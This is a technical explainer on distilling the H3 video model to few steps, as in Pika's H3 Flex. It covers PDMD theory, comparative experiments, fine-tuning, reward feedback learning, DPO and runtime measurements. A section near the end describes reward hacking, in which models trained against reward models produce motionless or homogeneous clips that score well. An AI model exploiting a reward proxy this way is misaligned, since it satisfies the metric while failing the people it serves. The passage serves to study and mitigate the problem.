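The average bound holds in any number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues also derive a stronger result, in which a typical update loses a substantial share of its error and almost none of its useful signal. This result requires the possible clips to vary in many directions. They measure this with an effective dimension, (tr Sigma)² / tr(Sigma²), which is 1,000 if the variation is spread equally over 1,000 directions and close to 1 if nearly all of it lies in one direction.

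The critic's error and the ideal update must also be nearly perpendicular to each other and to the typical deviation xi. The squared error must not be tiny compared with the spread, and the ideal update must not be enormously longer than the error. If all these conditions hold, the share of useful signal lost shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the effective dimension.

If a few directions dominate the variation, such as whether the camera pans left or right, r can differ greatly from one clip to the next. A typical update may then do much worse than the average. The projection can also remove useful signal when the ideal update and the error point the same way. If the student's clips are too dark and the critic's main error also concerns brightness, removing the error also removes part of the needed correction.

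The assumption that error and signal are nearly perpendicular is hard to reconcile with the delay model. If the student's clips of each kind already resemble the teacher's, the ideal correction and the lagging critic's error both lie along the line between the two kinds. The projection can still help in that case by weakening the correction, which then tolerates a longer delay, but it doesn't separate error from signal.

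Wang and colleagues could measure both the critic's error and the ideal update in a two-dimensional test with an exact teacher and a target of eight clusters in a ring. At the noise levels where the critic had substantial errors, PDMD removed an average of 68% of the squared error and 57% of the squared ideal update. Removing the component along a random line would remove half of each on average. PDMD reduced the average squared distance from the ideal update by 28%, compared with 16% for the random line, and improved 74% of the individual updates. These results support the argument that r points toward the error, but two dimensions are too few to test whether the useful signal survives.

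Nobody can compute the ideal update or the exact error on H3. The projection kept more than 80% of the update's length for most of training, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the removed part was error.

### Other routes to few steps

*GPD* (2026) divides video distillation into distribution matching, which includes DMD, and trajectory straightening, which works on the path from noise to clip. In progressive distillation, a student learns to cover several of the teacher's steps in one and can then serve as the teacher for a faster student. Halving the number of steps three times would take 48 steps to six, the same reduction *GPD* achieves with its progressive method. Consistency training trains the network to predict the same finished clip from every point along a path, so it can jump to the end from anywhere.

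Flow-map methods learn the average velocity over a long interval. In the calculus exercise, one Euler step with the starting velocity, −1, ended at 0. One step with the average velocity, −0.632, gives the correct 0.368. Nvidia's Parallel Decoding Distillation splits the interval into parts, predicts the velocity for all of them in parallel and trains on one part at a time. Nvidia reports that the method makes the generated videos significantly more diverse; low diversity is a weakness of DMD. Alibaba's PAI team has applied the method to H3 for eight or four steps, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Acc LoRA* (2026).

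Adversarial training, which uses a discriminator like the one in DMD2, can sharpen fine detail. It can also be unstable, because the student and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. Many methods combine several of these ideas. For example, rCM adds DMD to consistency training. FastH3, a four-step version of H3 described in ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026), uses DMD2.

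A student's quality depends on more than the choice among these methods. *Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that for an image model, the training data, the teacher's guidance and the mixture of tasks also mattered. H3 Flex has to handle text prompts, fixed frames and several kinds of reference, so a student trained well on text alone might still do poorly with the other inputs.

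The theory also does not identify six as the right number of steps. Wang and colleagues found that PDMD's quality was still limited with a single step and suggested that single-step generation might need an additional training objective, such as a discriminator. By early December 2026, 自由時報's *AI影片生成只需2步！pi-H3 1.5登場 RTX 3090約15秒就能生成5秒影片* (2026) had reported on pi-H3 1.5, a method from Stanford and former Luma AI researchers that needs two steps.

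## Controlled experiments on few-step versions of H3

Wang and colleagues tested PDMD on H3 by training several four-step students, each with a different method, and comparing their clips. They did not test H3 Flex, but they used the same starting model and basic training method as Pika, so their experiment is the closest controlled evidence on how cutting steps affects quality.

Every student made each clip with four function evaluations. The student and the critic both used rank-128 LoRA adapters on H3's attention and feed-forward layers. Besides PDMD, the researchers trained students with DMD, DMD2, rCM and AnyFlow, which adds DMD to flow-map training. They tried several learning rates for each of the other four methods and reported the best result. They also tested LarryVrh's community adapter and the original H3 at 50 steps and at four.

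Each model then made one clip for each of 387 prompts from VideoGen-Eval, a public set of test prompts. The clips had 124 frames, about five seconds, at 544p, and the random seed was always the same. An automatic score modeled on VBench, a widely used test suite for video, rated the pictures. It has a quality part, which combines seven measures such as flicker, smoothness and the amount of movement, and a semantic part, in which Qwen3.8-27B checks the clip against the prompt:

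total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5

Twenty annotators also compared PDMD's clips with those of each other model. They saw two clips made from the same prompt side by side and chose the better one or called it a tie. The last column below gives the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred PDMD's clip overall, minus the percentage in which they preferred the other clip.

| Model | Steps | Automatic total | Clips with substantial movement (%) | Annotators' preference for PDMD (points) |
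|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original H3 (teacher) | 50 | 82.41 | 66.67 | −37.0 |
| PDMD | 4 | 83.17 | 71.83 | |
| DMD | 4 | 82.76 | 61.76 | +29.7 |
| DMD2 | 4 | 82.27 | 59.95 | +35.2 |
| AnyFlow | 4 | 81.97 | 64.60 | +59.2 |
| LarryVrh's adapter | 4 | 81.57 | 54.78 | +34.6 |
| rCM | 4 | 81.18 | 58.40 | +43.7 |
| Original H3 | 4 | 79.48 | 44.44 | +70.3 |

PDMD came first among the four-step models on both the automatic score and the annotators' votes. Its automatic total is also 0.76 points higher than the teacher's, but the annotators preferred the teacher's clip in 51.2% of comparisons and PDMD's in 14.2%, with 34.6% ties. The percentages are consistent with one judgment for each of the 387 pairs, which would make the margin of error on the difference about 7 points, far smaller than the 37-point gap.

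Most of the gap came from visual quality, where the annotators chose the teacher in 43.4% of comparisons and PDMD in 8.0%. On motion, they rated 72.1% of the pairs as ties, and the teacher led by 11.9 points.

The sound lost less quality. PDMD scored best among the four-step models on all six automatic audio measures, which cover recording quality, the range of recognizable sounds and the match between sound and picture. Its sound and picture were out of sync by an average of 0.802 seconds, compared with 0.797 for the teacher and 0.905 for DMD. The annotators heard no difference in audio quality in 81.1% of the comparisons with the teacher. In the rest, the teacher led by 3.9 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

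### Why the automatic score missed the gap

The automatic total scores cover a narrow range. Annotators preferred PDMD's clips to those of the original H3 at four steps 79.3% of the time, yet the four-step H3 still scored 79.48, less than three points from the same model's score at 50 steps. A difference of 0.76 is therefore weak evidence of which clips people will like.

Part of the reason is what the score measures. A clip with a steady background, little flicker and smooth motion does well on several of the seven quality measures, even if a hand has six fingers. More movement also raises the score, whether or not it is convincing, and PDMD's clips moved more often than the teacher's.

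Averages and votes also measure different things. If the teacher's picture were slightly sharper in almost every pair, the average difference in sharpness would be small, but people comparing the clips side by side would choose the teacher nearly every time. A large lead in votes shows that a difference is consistent and visible, not that one clip is 37% worse than the other. A viewer who saw only PDMD's clip might not notice anything wrong.

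Wang and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and treat it as a limitation of the automatic measures. *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (Feng, Karkus and colleagues, 2026) uses VBench only as a reference, because the benchmark's scores are close together for strong models and its rankings can differ from people's preferences.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The researchers wanted to know whether PDMD's projection helps because it removes the right part of each update or just because it makes the updates smaller. On H3, the projection shortens the video update by a median of 12%, and smaller updates often make training steadier.

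Six students trained on H3 differed only in which part of the update they discarded. Plain DMD discarded nothing. Three others discarded, respectively, a random direction, the direction of the critic's score, and the difference between the teacher's prediction and the student's clip. A fifth kept only the part that PDMD, the sixth, discards. Between 500 and 3,000 iterations (each an update of either the student or the critic), PDMD's total held steady while the other five students' totals declined.

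The student that discarded a random direction behaved like DMD, because in a latent with millions of numbers a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given update, so removing it changes almost nothing. The student that kept only the part PDMD discards had by far the smallest updates, with a median of 11% of the original length, and it failed fastest. By 3,000 iterations it made the same pebble-like texture for every prompt. Small updates therefore don't seem to be what kept training stable, since this student should then have been the most stable of the six.

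Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the student, led to the same conclusion. At PDMD's learning rate, DMD's score fell to 70.07 by 2,500 iterations. At one-tenth of that rate, DMD took much longer to degrade and reached its best score, 82.76, at 5,500 iterations, but its colors still became too strong. PDMD with a 25% higher rate scored between 82.82 and 83.48 at all ten checkpoints up to 5,000 iterations.

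PDMD's lead over DMD in the table is only 0.41 points. Scores within one PDMD run varied by more than that from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the exact size of the lead means little. But even the lowest of those ten scores was above DMD's best, and the annotators saw a clear difference.

In another run, the researchers put back half of what PDMD removes. The student did about as well as PDMD for 2,000 iterations, but its score then fell to 74.90 at 5,000, so using half the projection only delayed the decline.

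Frequent critic updates were not essential either. With one critic update per student update instead of five, PDMD scored 82.90 and DMD 82.37.

These tests show fairly convincingly that the direction matters. It is harder to establish that it matters because it contains the critic's error, since nobody can measure that error on H3. When the researchers decoded some updates into pictures, the DMD versions had a fine speckle that was much weaker after the projection. This fits the theory, but it is a visual impression from one point in training.

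### A smaller model whose student beat its teacher

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a version of Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters (H3 has 33 billion). Wan2.1 runs its network twice per step, so its 50 steps take 100 runs, while the PDMD student took four.

The student scored 83.73 on VBench and the teacher 83.06, and this time the annotators also favored the student. Over 95 prompts, they preferred it by 17.6 points on visual quality and 24.3 points on motion. The two were almost level on how well the clip followed the prompt.

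A student model can outperform the teacher it was trained to imitate because DMD penalizes it only lightly for leaving out part of the teacher's range. The student can therefore drop many of the teacher's poorer results. If the teacher makes a lot of poor clips, as small models tend to, the benefit of dropping them can outweigh the loss from using fewer steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that H3 sets a higher standard, which is harder for a four-step student to match.

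However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's quality, because the researchers trained all of Wan2.1's weights but only adapters for H3, and used different prompts and resolutions for the two models.

DMD's decline was even clearer on Wan2.1. Its total score peaked at 1,500 iterations and fell to 56.09 by 7,500, while PDMD's stayed above 83 from 5,000 to 10,000.

### Two steps and one step

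With two steps on H3, PDMD's best checkpoint scored 82.88 and DMD's 81.58. PDMD again scored higher than the 50-step teacher, which is another reason to distrust small differences in this score. In the example clips, Wang and colleagues saw slightly worse motion and less realistic textures at two steps than at four. Synchronization was also slightly worse, with the average gap rising from 0.802 to 0.838 seconds.

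One step was too few, and the clips looked smeared.

### What carries over to H3 Flex

The H3 experiment makes it plausible that PDMD can train a usable few-step adapter for H3 that avoids the color problems of DMD and keeps sound synchronized. It also gives reason to expect some visible loss of quality compared with 50 steps. None of its numbers were measured on H3 Flex. Pika used six steps instead of four, started from a teacher it had fine-tuned, and followed distillation with preference training, which adjusts a model toward outputs that people favor.

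The two extra steps in H3 Flex probably help with detail. If a four-step model spaces its base levels evenly and uses H3's usual shift of 12, its steps start at the same picture noise levels as the first four steps of H3 Flex. Its last step then has to turn a draft that is 80% noise into a finished clip, while H3 Flex has two more steps after that one. Those steps come late, when the model is mostly adding fine detail, and PDMD was most clearly worse than its teacher on visual quality.

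H3 Flex's extra steps may do less for large movements. Feng and colleagues measured how the velocity changes along H3's path from noise to clip, using four long steps. A simple two-term curve accounted for 90% of the change in the last step but only 46% in the first. The path's bending is therefore most complicated near the start, where H3 Flex takes no smaller steps than the four-step schedule above.

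Fine-tuning and preference training could change the result in either direction. A student distilled from Pika's teacher should produce output like that teacher's, so it might differ from the original H3 even if the distillation were perfect. If annotators preferred H3 Flex to H3, the six-step training would not necessarily be the reason.

Wang and colleagues also scored only five-second, 544p clips made from text. They show 14.4-second clips at 768p from the same method, but only as examples. H3 Flex makes clips of up to 15 seconds at 768p and accepts references, which require separate training. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), a paper on another distillation method for H3, reports that the reference version of its student model trained on 20,000 instructions paired with 12,000 clips. Even that set consisted mainly of video and audio references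 and did not cover every possible mixture.

*On-Policy Codec Distillation for Efficient All-in-One Video Generation* (2026) provides a little outside evidence on few-step models with references. It describes an adapter that saves time by dropping most of the reference tokens, and it lists H3 Flex among the few-step H3 releases. Its examples combine the adapter with few-step models without further training. The combined models still follow the references in these examples, but example clips can't show how often a model fails.

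### Other controlled comparisons

Two other teams compared their own four-step H3 students with existing methods. Their studies are less directly relevant to Pika's method, but one team tested variety, which Wang and colleagues did not.

*DMAD* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces DMD's critic with a discriminator that has two outputs. One learns to distinguish the student's clips from the teacher's, and the other learns to distinguish the student's clips from real footage. Excluding ties, raters preferred the resulting student to DMD2 on 79.1% of prompts and to rCM on 84.6%. Their preferences were strongest for picture and sound quality. Most of the paper's authors also worked on PDMD.

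With ties left out in the same way, PDMD won about 76% of its comparisons with DMD2 and 78% of those with rCM. DMAD's higher percentages don't show that it is the better method, because they are based on the majority vote on each prompt, which tends to exaggerate a lead. For example, if each of three raters has a 70% chance of preferring a clip, the majority will prefer it 78% of the time. The two studies also used separately trained versions of DMD2 and rCM.

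Feng and colleagues, from Nvidia, EPFL and Stanford, went back to training the student to follow the teacher's path. Their student predicts a curve for each long step. During training, the teacher computes its velocity at points along that curve, and the student adjusts its prediction to match. After training, the student needs only the average velocity over the step, so the curve adds no computation to generation.

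They compared this student with version 1.1 of LightX2V Turbo, a widely used four-step adapter trained with DMD. Each model made three clips for each of 100 prompts at 768p. Human raters, who saw all three clips from each model together, gave the new student a preference share of 63.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also rated frames from the clips on scales of 1 to 4. The two models scored about the same for motion and the quality of individual frames, but the new student scored 2.81 for diversity and LightX2V Turbo scored 1.55. In one snowboarding example, two clips from LightX2V Turbo had nearly the same framing and pose even though they started from different noise.

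This is a fair comparison of two adapters but a weaker test of the methods behind them. Feng and colleagues used LightX2V Turbo as released, so the adapters also differ in their training data and settings. The raters were also asked to consider diversity, so the 63.4% doesn't only reflect how good each clip looked.

The low diversity score still matters for H3 Flex because PDMD shares DMD's tendency to lose variety. Wang and colleagues say their video experiments do not establish that PDMD preserves diversity. They tested this problem only in two dimensions, with two equally common clusters and a critic that learned much more slowly than the student. DMD produced only one cluster in 14 of 20 runs, compared with three of 20 for PDMD. When they halved both learning rates, the counts rose to 19 for DMD and 12 for PDMD.

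### Community adapters and makers' demonstrations

For most other few-step versions of H3, the evidence consists of example clips and developers' descriptions. These versions vary considerably in how they reduce computation.

| Version | Steps | Method |
|---|---|---|
| LarryVrh's Turbo LoRA, version 4 | 3 or more | Few-step adapter |
| LightX2V Turbo | 4 or 8 | DMD |
| Alibaba PAI's adapters | 8, 6 or 4 | Parallel Decoding Distillation |
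| HyperFlow | 8 | Few-step adapter |
| FastH3 Preview v1 | 4 | DMD2 and sparse attention |
| VDN-H3 | 8 | Distillation and a faster form of attention |
| pi-H3 1.5 | 2 or 4 | pi-Flow, with no separate video decoder |

LarryVrh's adapter was the first of these, released on August 5, 2026, two days after H3's weights. At four steps its pictures were noticeably soft and its sound was weak, and *MiniMax-H3 Turbo LoRA* recommended six to eight steps for a sharp result. A few days later, ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA v4* (2026) reported that version 4 had much better fine detail, could run in three steps and no longer made surfaces look plastic.

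Wang and colleagues tested version 4, so we can check some of this. Its sound was better than the other rivals' on four of the six audio measures, which suggests that the early weakness had gone. But only 54.78% of its clips had substantial movement, 12 points fewer than for the 50-step H3. LarryVrh had added training for static shots, and *MiniMax-H3 Turbo LoRA* warned of a trade-off in scenes with large, fast motion at four steps.

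The LightX2V team released its first preview on August 7 and two more versions four days later. One took eight steps and, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo LoRA v1.0*, could also run in four. The other took four steps and was trained at 768p with a video shift of 6 instead of 12. The lower shift leaves less noise for the last step to remove. A later variant skips 85% of the attention computation. The demonstration in ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Turbo-SLA* compares this variant with H3 at 30 steps, so it doesn't show the difference from the full 50.

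A user who tried an early four-step LightX2V adapter noticed that pronunciation shifted and some of the sound broke up in a few clips with Persian and Kurdish speech, according to *MiniMax H3 FL2VA 4-Step Merged Model + Attention/MLP LoRA Splits*. The sample is tiny, but the problem is plausible because a student model can lose abilities that its training prompts rarely exercise, and standard tests could easily miss the loss. The same user attributed distorted faces in wide shots to H3 itself, not the adapter.

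Alibaba's adapters come with extra output layers. Their method divides the path from noise to clip into 32 intervals, each with its own copy of the output layer, and each step combines the copies for the intervals it covers. With eight steps, each covers four intervals. ComfyUI Wiki describes a six-step option in which the first two steps cover eight intervals each and the other four cover four each. An ordinary LoRA loader ignores the extra layers and loses the benefit of the distillation.

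Alibaba PAI's *MiniMax-H3-Acc-LoRAs* shows its eight-step results beside those of the original H3 and the four-step LightX2V Turbo. It uses LightX2V's test cases, which makes it harder to pick only favorable prompts. But the page gives no scores, and Alibaba's adapter used twice as many steps as LightX2V Turbo.

FastH3's developers were fairly open about its limitations. According to ComfyUI Wiki, difficult motion, fine detail and some audio can be worse than in the original H3, and the first preview accepts only text. The model also skips 90% of the attention computation, so the lower quality can't be attributed entirely to using four steps. The release includes adapters with full attention, which would let someone separate the two effects.

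VDN-H3 has the same complication. A team from UC Berkeley, UT Austin and the company Impossible replaced H3's long-range attention with a method whose computation grows in proportion to the clip's length instead of its square. They then distilled the modified 50-step model to eight steps, according to OpenVDN's *vdn-minimax-h3*. ComfyUI Wiki's *VDN-H3* (2026) repeats the developers' description of the quality as nearly lossless.

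Each step of pi-H3 does more than an Euler step, so the two-step version need not contradict the poor results that Wang and colleagues had with very few steps. *pi-Flow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original method for images. In each step, the large network runs once to produce a compact rule for the velocity, which the program then applies over a series of small updates. Two steps of pi-H3 can therefore follow a curved path that two Euler steps would replace with two straight segments.

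Version 1.5, which 自由時報 covered on December 4, 2026, also produces pixels directly in the last denoising step, so it doesn't need H3's video decoder. Its developers say it flickers less than earlier versions and that clips made from a photograph stay closer to the photograph over time. They also warn that it is more sensitive to prompt wording. With a short or loosely written prompt, it may do worse than version 1.0.

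## Fine-tuning and preference training by Pika

According to 东方财富网's summary of Pika's technical blog, Pika first fine-tuned MiniMax H3 on an internal dataset of video with sound, then distilled the resulting model to six steps. Finally, it trained LoRA adapters with reward feedback learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), two methods that use judgments of which clips are better. Pika intended this last stage to make clips sharper, more attractive and more faithful to instructions.

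Pika took the same approach with its earlier sound-effects model, Pika SFX, refining the distilled student model on selected high-quality data with human feedback.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's original training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. For H3, an example would be a clip with its soundtrack and a written description. As before, the network estimates the velocity of a noisy latent, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, a paper on preference training for video, give the standard loss:

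loss = average of ||v(x_t, t, c) − (noise − x_0)||²

Here x_0 is the clean latent, x_t is its blend with noise at level t, c is the prompt, and v is the network's estimate.

Training on this loss moves the model toward whatever the examples have in common. If most of them are product shots with slow camera movements, the model will make more shots like that, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. gen-ai.news describes H3 Flex as a model for multi-shot stories, motion graphics, product films and reference-guided animation, so Pika probably chose examples of these.

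Sound needs separate attention because it makes up only about 1% of an H3 clip's tokens. If the program averaged the error over all tokens, the sound could get much worse without visibly affecting the loss. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* gives picture and sound equal weight in its distillation of H3.

Fine-tuning can also undo part of MiniMax's guidance distillation, which trained H3 to exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Suppose the correct velocity is 1.0 with the prompt and 0.6 without it. Exaggerating the difference threefold gives 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.8, and H3 has learned to output that value directly. But the loss above compares the output with real footage, for which the best estimate is 1.0. Fine-tuning therefore moves the output from 1.8 toward 1.0, and the model may follow prompts less closely even as the loss falls. Developers can limit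 the damage by making only small changes to the weights or by repeating the guidance distillation afterward. In H3 Flex, the later training on following instructions may also have repaired some of the damage.

### Why Pika fine-tuned the teacher first

PDMD uses no real footage, so during distillation Pika's dataset could affect the student only through the teacher.

In the earlier one-number model, the original teacher makes the clips 2 and −2 equally often. Suppose fine-tuning changes this to 80% and 20%, while the student still makes each clip half the time. Given a noisy clip at 0, halfway between the two, the critic predicts 0. The original teacher would also predict 0, so the student would not change. The fine-tuned teacher predicts 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2, which pushes the student's clip toward 2. In the ideal case, this continues until 80% of the student's clips are also 2.

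Fine-tuning after distillation would work less well than fine-tuning before it. The fine-tuning loss trains the model toward the average velocity, which works well only in short steps, so applying it to a six-step student would gradually undo the distillation.

According to CMU, students in the project with Nvidia and Pika trained a model in the same order as Pika, on a small scale. They fine-tuned the video model Wan on a custom effect called "Squish" and then distilled the fine-tuned model into a few-step generator.

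### Reward feedback learning

Fine-tuning trains the model on good examples but does not rate the clips that the model itself makes. In reward feedback learning, a separate network called a reward model rates those clips by predicting how much people would like them. *ImageReward* (Xu et al., 2023) introduced the method for images.

To train a reward model, developers usually collect choices between two outputs made from the same prompt. They then fit scores to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

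probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

Next, the developers freeze the reward model and use it to train the video model. The video model generates a clip, the reward model scores it, and the program calculates how a small change in each of the video model's weights would affect the score. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the score. Tracing these effects back through every denoising step would take a lot of memory, so Su and colleagues do it only for the last step.

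The method suits a model that needs few steps. Each training clip takes six runs of the transformer instead of 50, and the reward model scores the kind of clip that users will get, including any flaws that distillation introduced.

Decoding also takes a lot of computation, because most reward models work on finished pictures, and the calculation has to pass back through the decoder that produced them. Some newer reward models score the latent directly. This takes less computation, but Su and colleagues argue that it also makes the scores easier to exploit.

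### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it for language models in 2023. The loss for one pair is:

loss = −log sigmoid(beta · [log(p(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)) − log(p(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x))])

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply that people preferred, and y_l is the other reply. A reply's probability is p under the model being trained and p_ref under a frozen copy from before training. The sigmoid is 1 / (1 + e^−z), the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger beta keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

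At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the other, the bracket rises to 1.39. With beta at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

The formula comes from a trade-off between a high reward and staying close to the frozen copy. Suppose the goal is the highest average reward r, minus beta times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the frozen copy. The best possible model then has

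p = p_ref · e^(r / beta) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = beta · log(p / p_ref) + beta · log Z. Z is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the DPO loss.

A language model can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities of the reply's tokens. A diffusion model has no such shortcut, because many different series of drafts can end in the same clip, and the clip's probability depends on all of them. Wallace and colleagues got around this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO, which replaces the probabilities with denoising errors. Roughly speaking, a model makes smaller errors when it denoises the kinds of clip it is likely to generate. For a model that estimates velocity, the loss becomes:

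loss = −log sigmoid(−k · [(E(w) − E_ref(w)) − (E(l) − E_ref(l))])

E is the squared velocity error from the fine-tuning loss, measured on the preferred clip (w) or the other clip (l) after adding noise. E_ref is the frozen copy's error on the same noisy clip, and k combines beta with a weight for the noise level.

Suppose all the errors start at 1. If the error on the preferred clip falls to 0.9 and the error on the other rises to 1.05, the bracket is −0.15 and the loss goes down. But the bracket is also −0.15 if the two errors rise to 1.1 and 1.25. The loss can therefore fall while the model gets worse at denoising both clips.

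A model distilled to run in six steps no longer estimates the plain average velocity, so its denoising error is a less reliable measure of how likely it is to make a given clip. Pika would have had to account for this if it applied DPO directly to the distilled model.

The measured benefit of DPO on video can be small. In a comparison by Su and colleagues, Diffusion-DPO raised the small Wan2.1 model's VBench total from 83.96 to 84.41, too slight a gain to be good evidence of what viewers would prefer.

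### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates people's preferences. A video model trained against it for long enough can reach high scores through features that have little to do with quality, which researchers call reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in language models in 2022 and found that as training pushed the score up, quality rose at first and then fell.

Su and colleagues saw the decline in video when they trained Wan2.1 against a frozen reward model that scored latents.

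| Training step | Reward score | Clips with substantial movement (%) | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The reward rose by 17% while the share of clips with substantial movement fell by more than half. Consistency improved, probably because a subject that hardly moves is easy to keep the same. By step 500, the reward model gave generated latents an average score of 0.753, compared with 0.554 for latents of real footage. The generated clips had also become more alike, as measured with the reward model's features.

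During this run, Pika continued to train the model on real footage to keep it from drifting. Without this training, the clips began to blur at around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists motionless clips as a symptom of reward hacking, along with blurry frames, distorted shapes and less varied output. One cause it gives is that reward models capture only part of what people like. Another is that some training methods rescale scores within each group of outputs, which can turn a negligible difference into a strong signal.

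Two of Pika's three aims, attractiveness and sharpness, can largely be judged from a single frame. A reward model that judged only those would not reward motion, and could favor still scenes because they have no motion blur. Loss of variety is also a concern, because distillation with DMD or PDMD may already have reduced variety before preference training.

Combining several rewards reduces reward hacking to some extent. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes image models that learned to satisfy an automatic check for the requested objects by simplifying or omitting the background. Adding a second reward based on human preferences brought back richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but the models could still come to rely on shortcuts in a long training run, so the paper recommends stopping early.

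The choice of reward model also matters. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) takes its feedback from a frozen, general vision-language model that assesses several aspects of a clip. Over a long training run, it was the only method in the comparison that stayed above the original model's score on VBench-2.0, a newer version of VBench. When the original model had failed to make a satisfactory clip, training with purpose-built scorers such as PickScore and VideoAlign shifted the style or caused visible distortion. The paper suggests this is likely because training a general model to output a single score weakens its understanding of video, so it relies on superficial cues.

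*SHIFT* (2026) lists other safeguards, including penalties for moving too far from the original model and reward models that change during training. Su and colleagues' own method, CoRe, takes the second approach. It updates the reward model ten times for each update of the video model, using the video model's latest clips and pairs of better and worse real clips. CoRe also pulls the features of generated clips toward those of good real footage.

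Updating the reward model was not enough by itself. In a version without some of the other safeguards, the share of clips with substantial movement fell from 83.72% to 16.67% in 100 training steps. The full method reached 86.72% and raised the average of six VBench measures from 81.38 to 84.05. The entire gain came from movement, as the average of the other five measures fell by about half a point. Image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.40.

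### Gaps in the published account

东方财富网's summary does not mention the size of Pika's dataset, the source of the footage, the reward models, the number of preference pairs or who judged them. It condenses a longer post, so Pika may have disclosed these details there. Pika reported using about 100,000 video samples in one training stage of a different model, which streams video as it generates it.

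The source of the footage matters for more than quality. "Internal" means only that Pika holds the dataset, not that it filmed or licensed the clips.

The summary also gives no results for the separate stages. Measuring what each stage changed would require at least four models, each compared with the one before it: the original H3, the fine-tuned teacher, the distilled student, and the student after preference training. Separating the effects of reward feedback learning from those of DPO would require a fifth model.

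Users can't make this comparison with the downloadable files, because Pika's single adapter for each H3 variant has to contain the changes from all three stages. Two LoRA corrections, B1 · A1 and B2 · A2, can be added and stored as one correction of higher rank, but a user who has only the sum can't tell which part came from which stage. Turning down the adapter's strength would weaken all the changes together, including the ability to work in six steps.

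Wang and colleagues have published their PDMD code, so outside researchers could distill the original H3 to six steps and compare the result with H3 Flex. If the distillation settings were similar, most of the difference would come from Pika's fine-tuning and preference training combined.

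## Timing tests and what the seven seconds measures

Pika's figure of 7 seconds for a 15-second, 768p clip counts only the time the transformer runs. That is about 2.1 times playback speed. As Spider's Web reported, the figure leaves out handling the request, preparing the inputs, decoding the latent, processing the sound and sending the file. Pika did not promise the same speed for every prompt. A user may therefore wait longer than the clip lasts, especially with reference material, a higher resolution or extra sound editing.

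Spider's Web does not name the chip Pika used or say how many it used for the clip. Both affect the wait, which a company can shorten by dividing a clip's tokens among more chips.

### How long the other stages take

The most detailed timings of an H3 model come from vLLM, which tested the four-step FastH3 on eight Nvidia B300s, which are recent data-center chips. The clock started when a program sent the request and stopped when it had received the complete video file. The server had already loaded the model and handled one practice request, so the times below don't include startup.

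| Stage | 5-second clip | 10-second clip | 15-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, four steps | 2.8 s | 5.5 s | 9.5 s |
| Decoding picture and sound | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Moving the frames and building the file | 0.9 s | 1.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Whole request | 4.4–4.6 s | 8.7 s | 14.1–14.2 s |

Work outside the transformer took about 4.6 seconds for the 15-second clip. If H3 Flex had the same overhead, its 7 seconds would become 11.6. The finished file would still take less time to produce than to play, but at 1.3 times playback speed instead of 2.1.

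Moving the frames takes so long because decoding decompresses them. The 1.1 billion color values of a 15-second clip fill 4.5 GB in the 32-bit format the decoder produces. vLLM reduces each value to one byte before the data leaves the graphics chip, so only 1.1 GB has to be moved. The CPU then compresses the frames into an MP4 file. The vLLM project estimates that decoding, moving and compressing the frames at the same time, instead of one after another, could save up to 1.75 seconds on a 10-second clip.

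All eight chips shared the decoding, which took 1.9 seconds. That is about 15 chip-seconds, so a single B300 might need around 15 seconds to decode a 15-second clip, or probably a little less, because dividing the work adds some overhead. A service that decoded on one chip might therefore be unable to generate clips faster than they play, however fast its transformer was.

A hosted service has further delays that vLLM's test did not include, such as waiting for a free server and rewriting the user's prompt as a detailed script, as MiniMax's H3-Context-IR does. The hosting company fal runs its own accelerated version of H3, called H3 Max. According to fal's *MiniMax H3 Max video generator*, rewriting the prompt usually adds about a second at the default setting and can take up to 30 seconds at the most thorough one.

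### What hardware the seven seconds implies

Six steps in 7 seconds is 1.17 seconds per step. In vLLM's test, FastH3 took 2.38 seconds per step on a clip of the same length and resolution. At that pace, six steps would take 14.3 seconds, about twice Pika's figure. Pika therefore used more or faster chips than the eight B300s in vLLM's test, did less work in each step, or ran better-tuned software.

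vLLM tried two ways to make each step of the original H3 faster. Using 8-bit numbers in the attention calculation made the model 1.21 times faster, and skipping the least important parts of that calculation made it 1.08 times faster. Together they made it 1.24 times faster but changed the picture somewhat. Storing the weights in 8 bits saved only about 5% of the time, but greatly reduced the memory needed.

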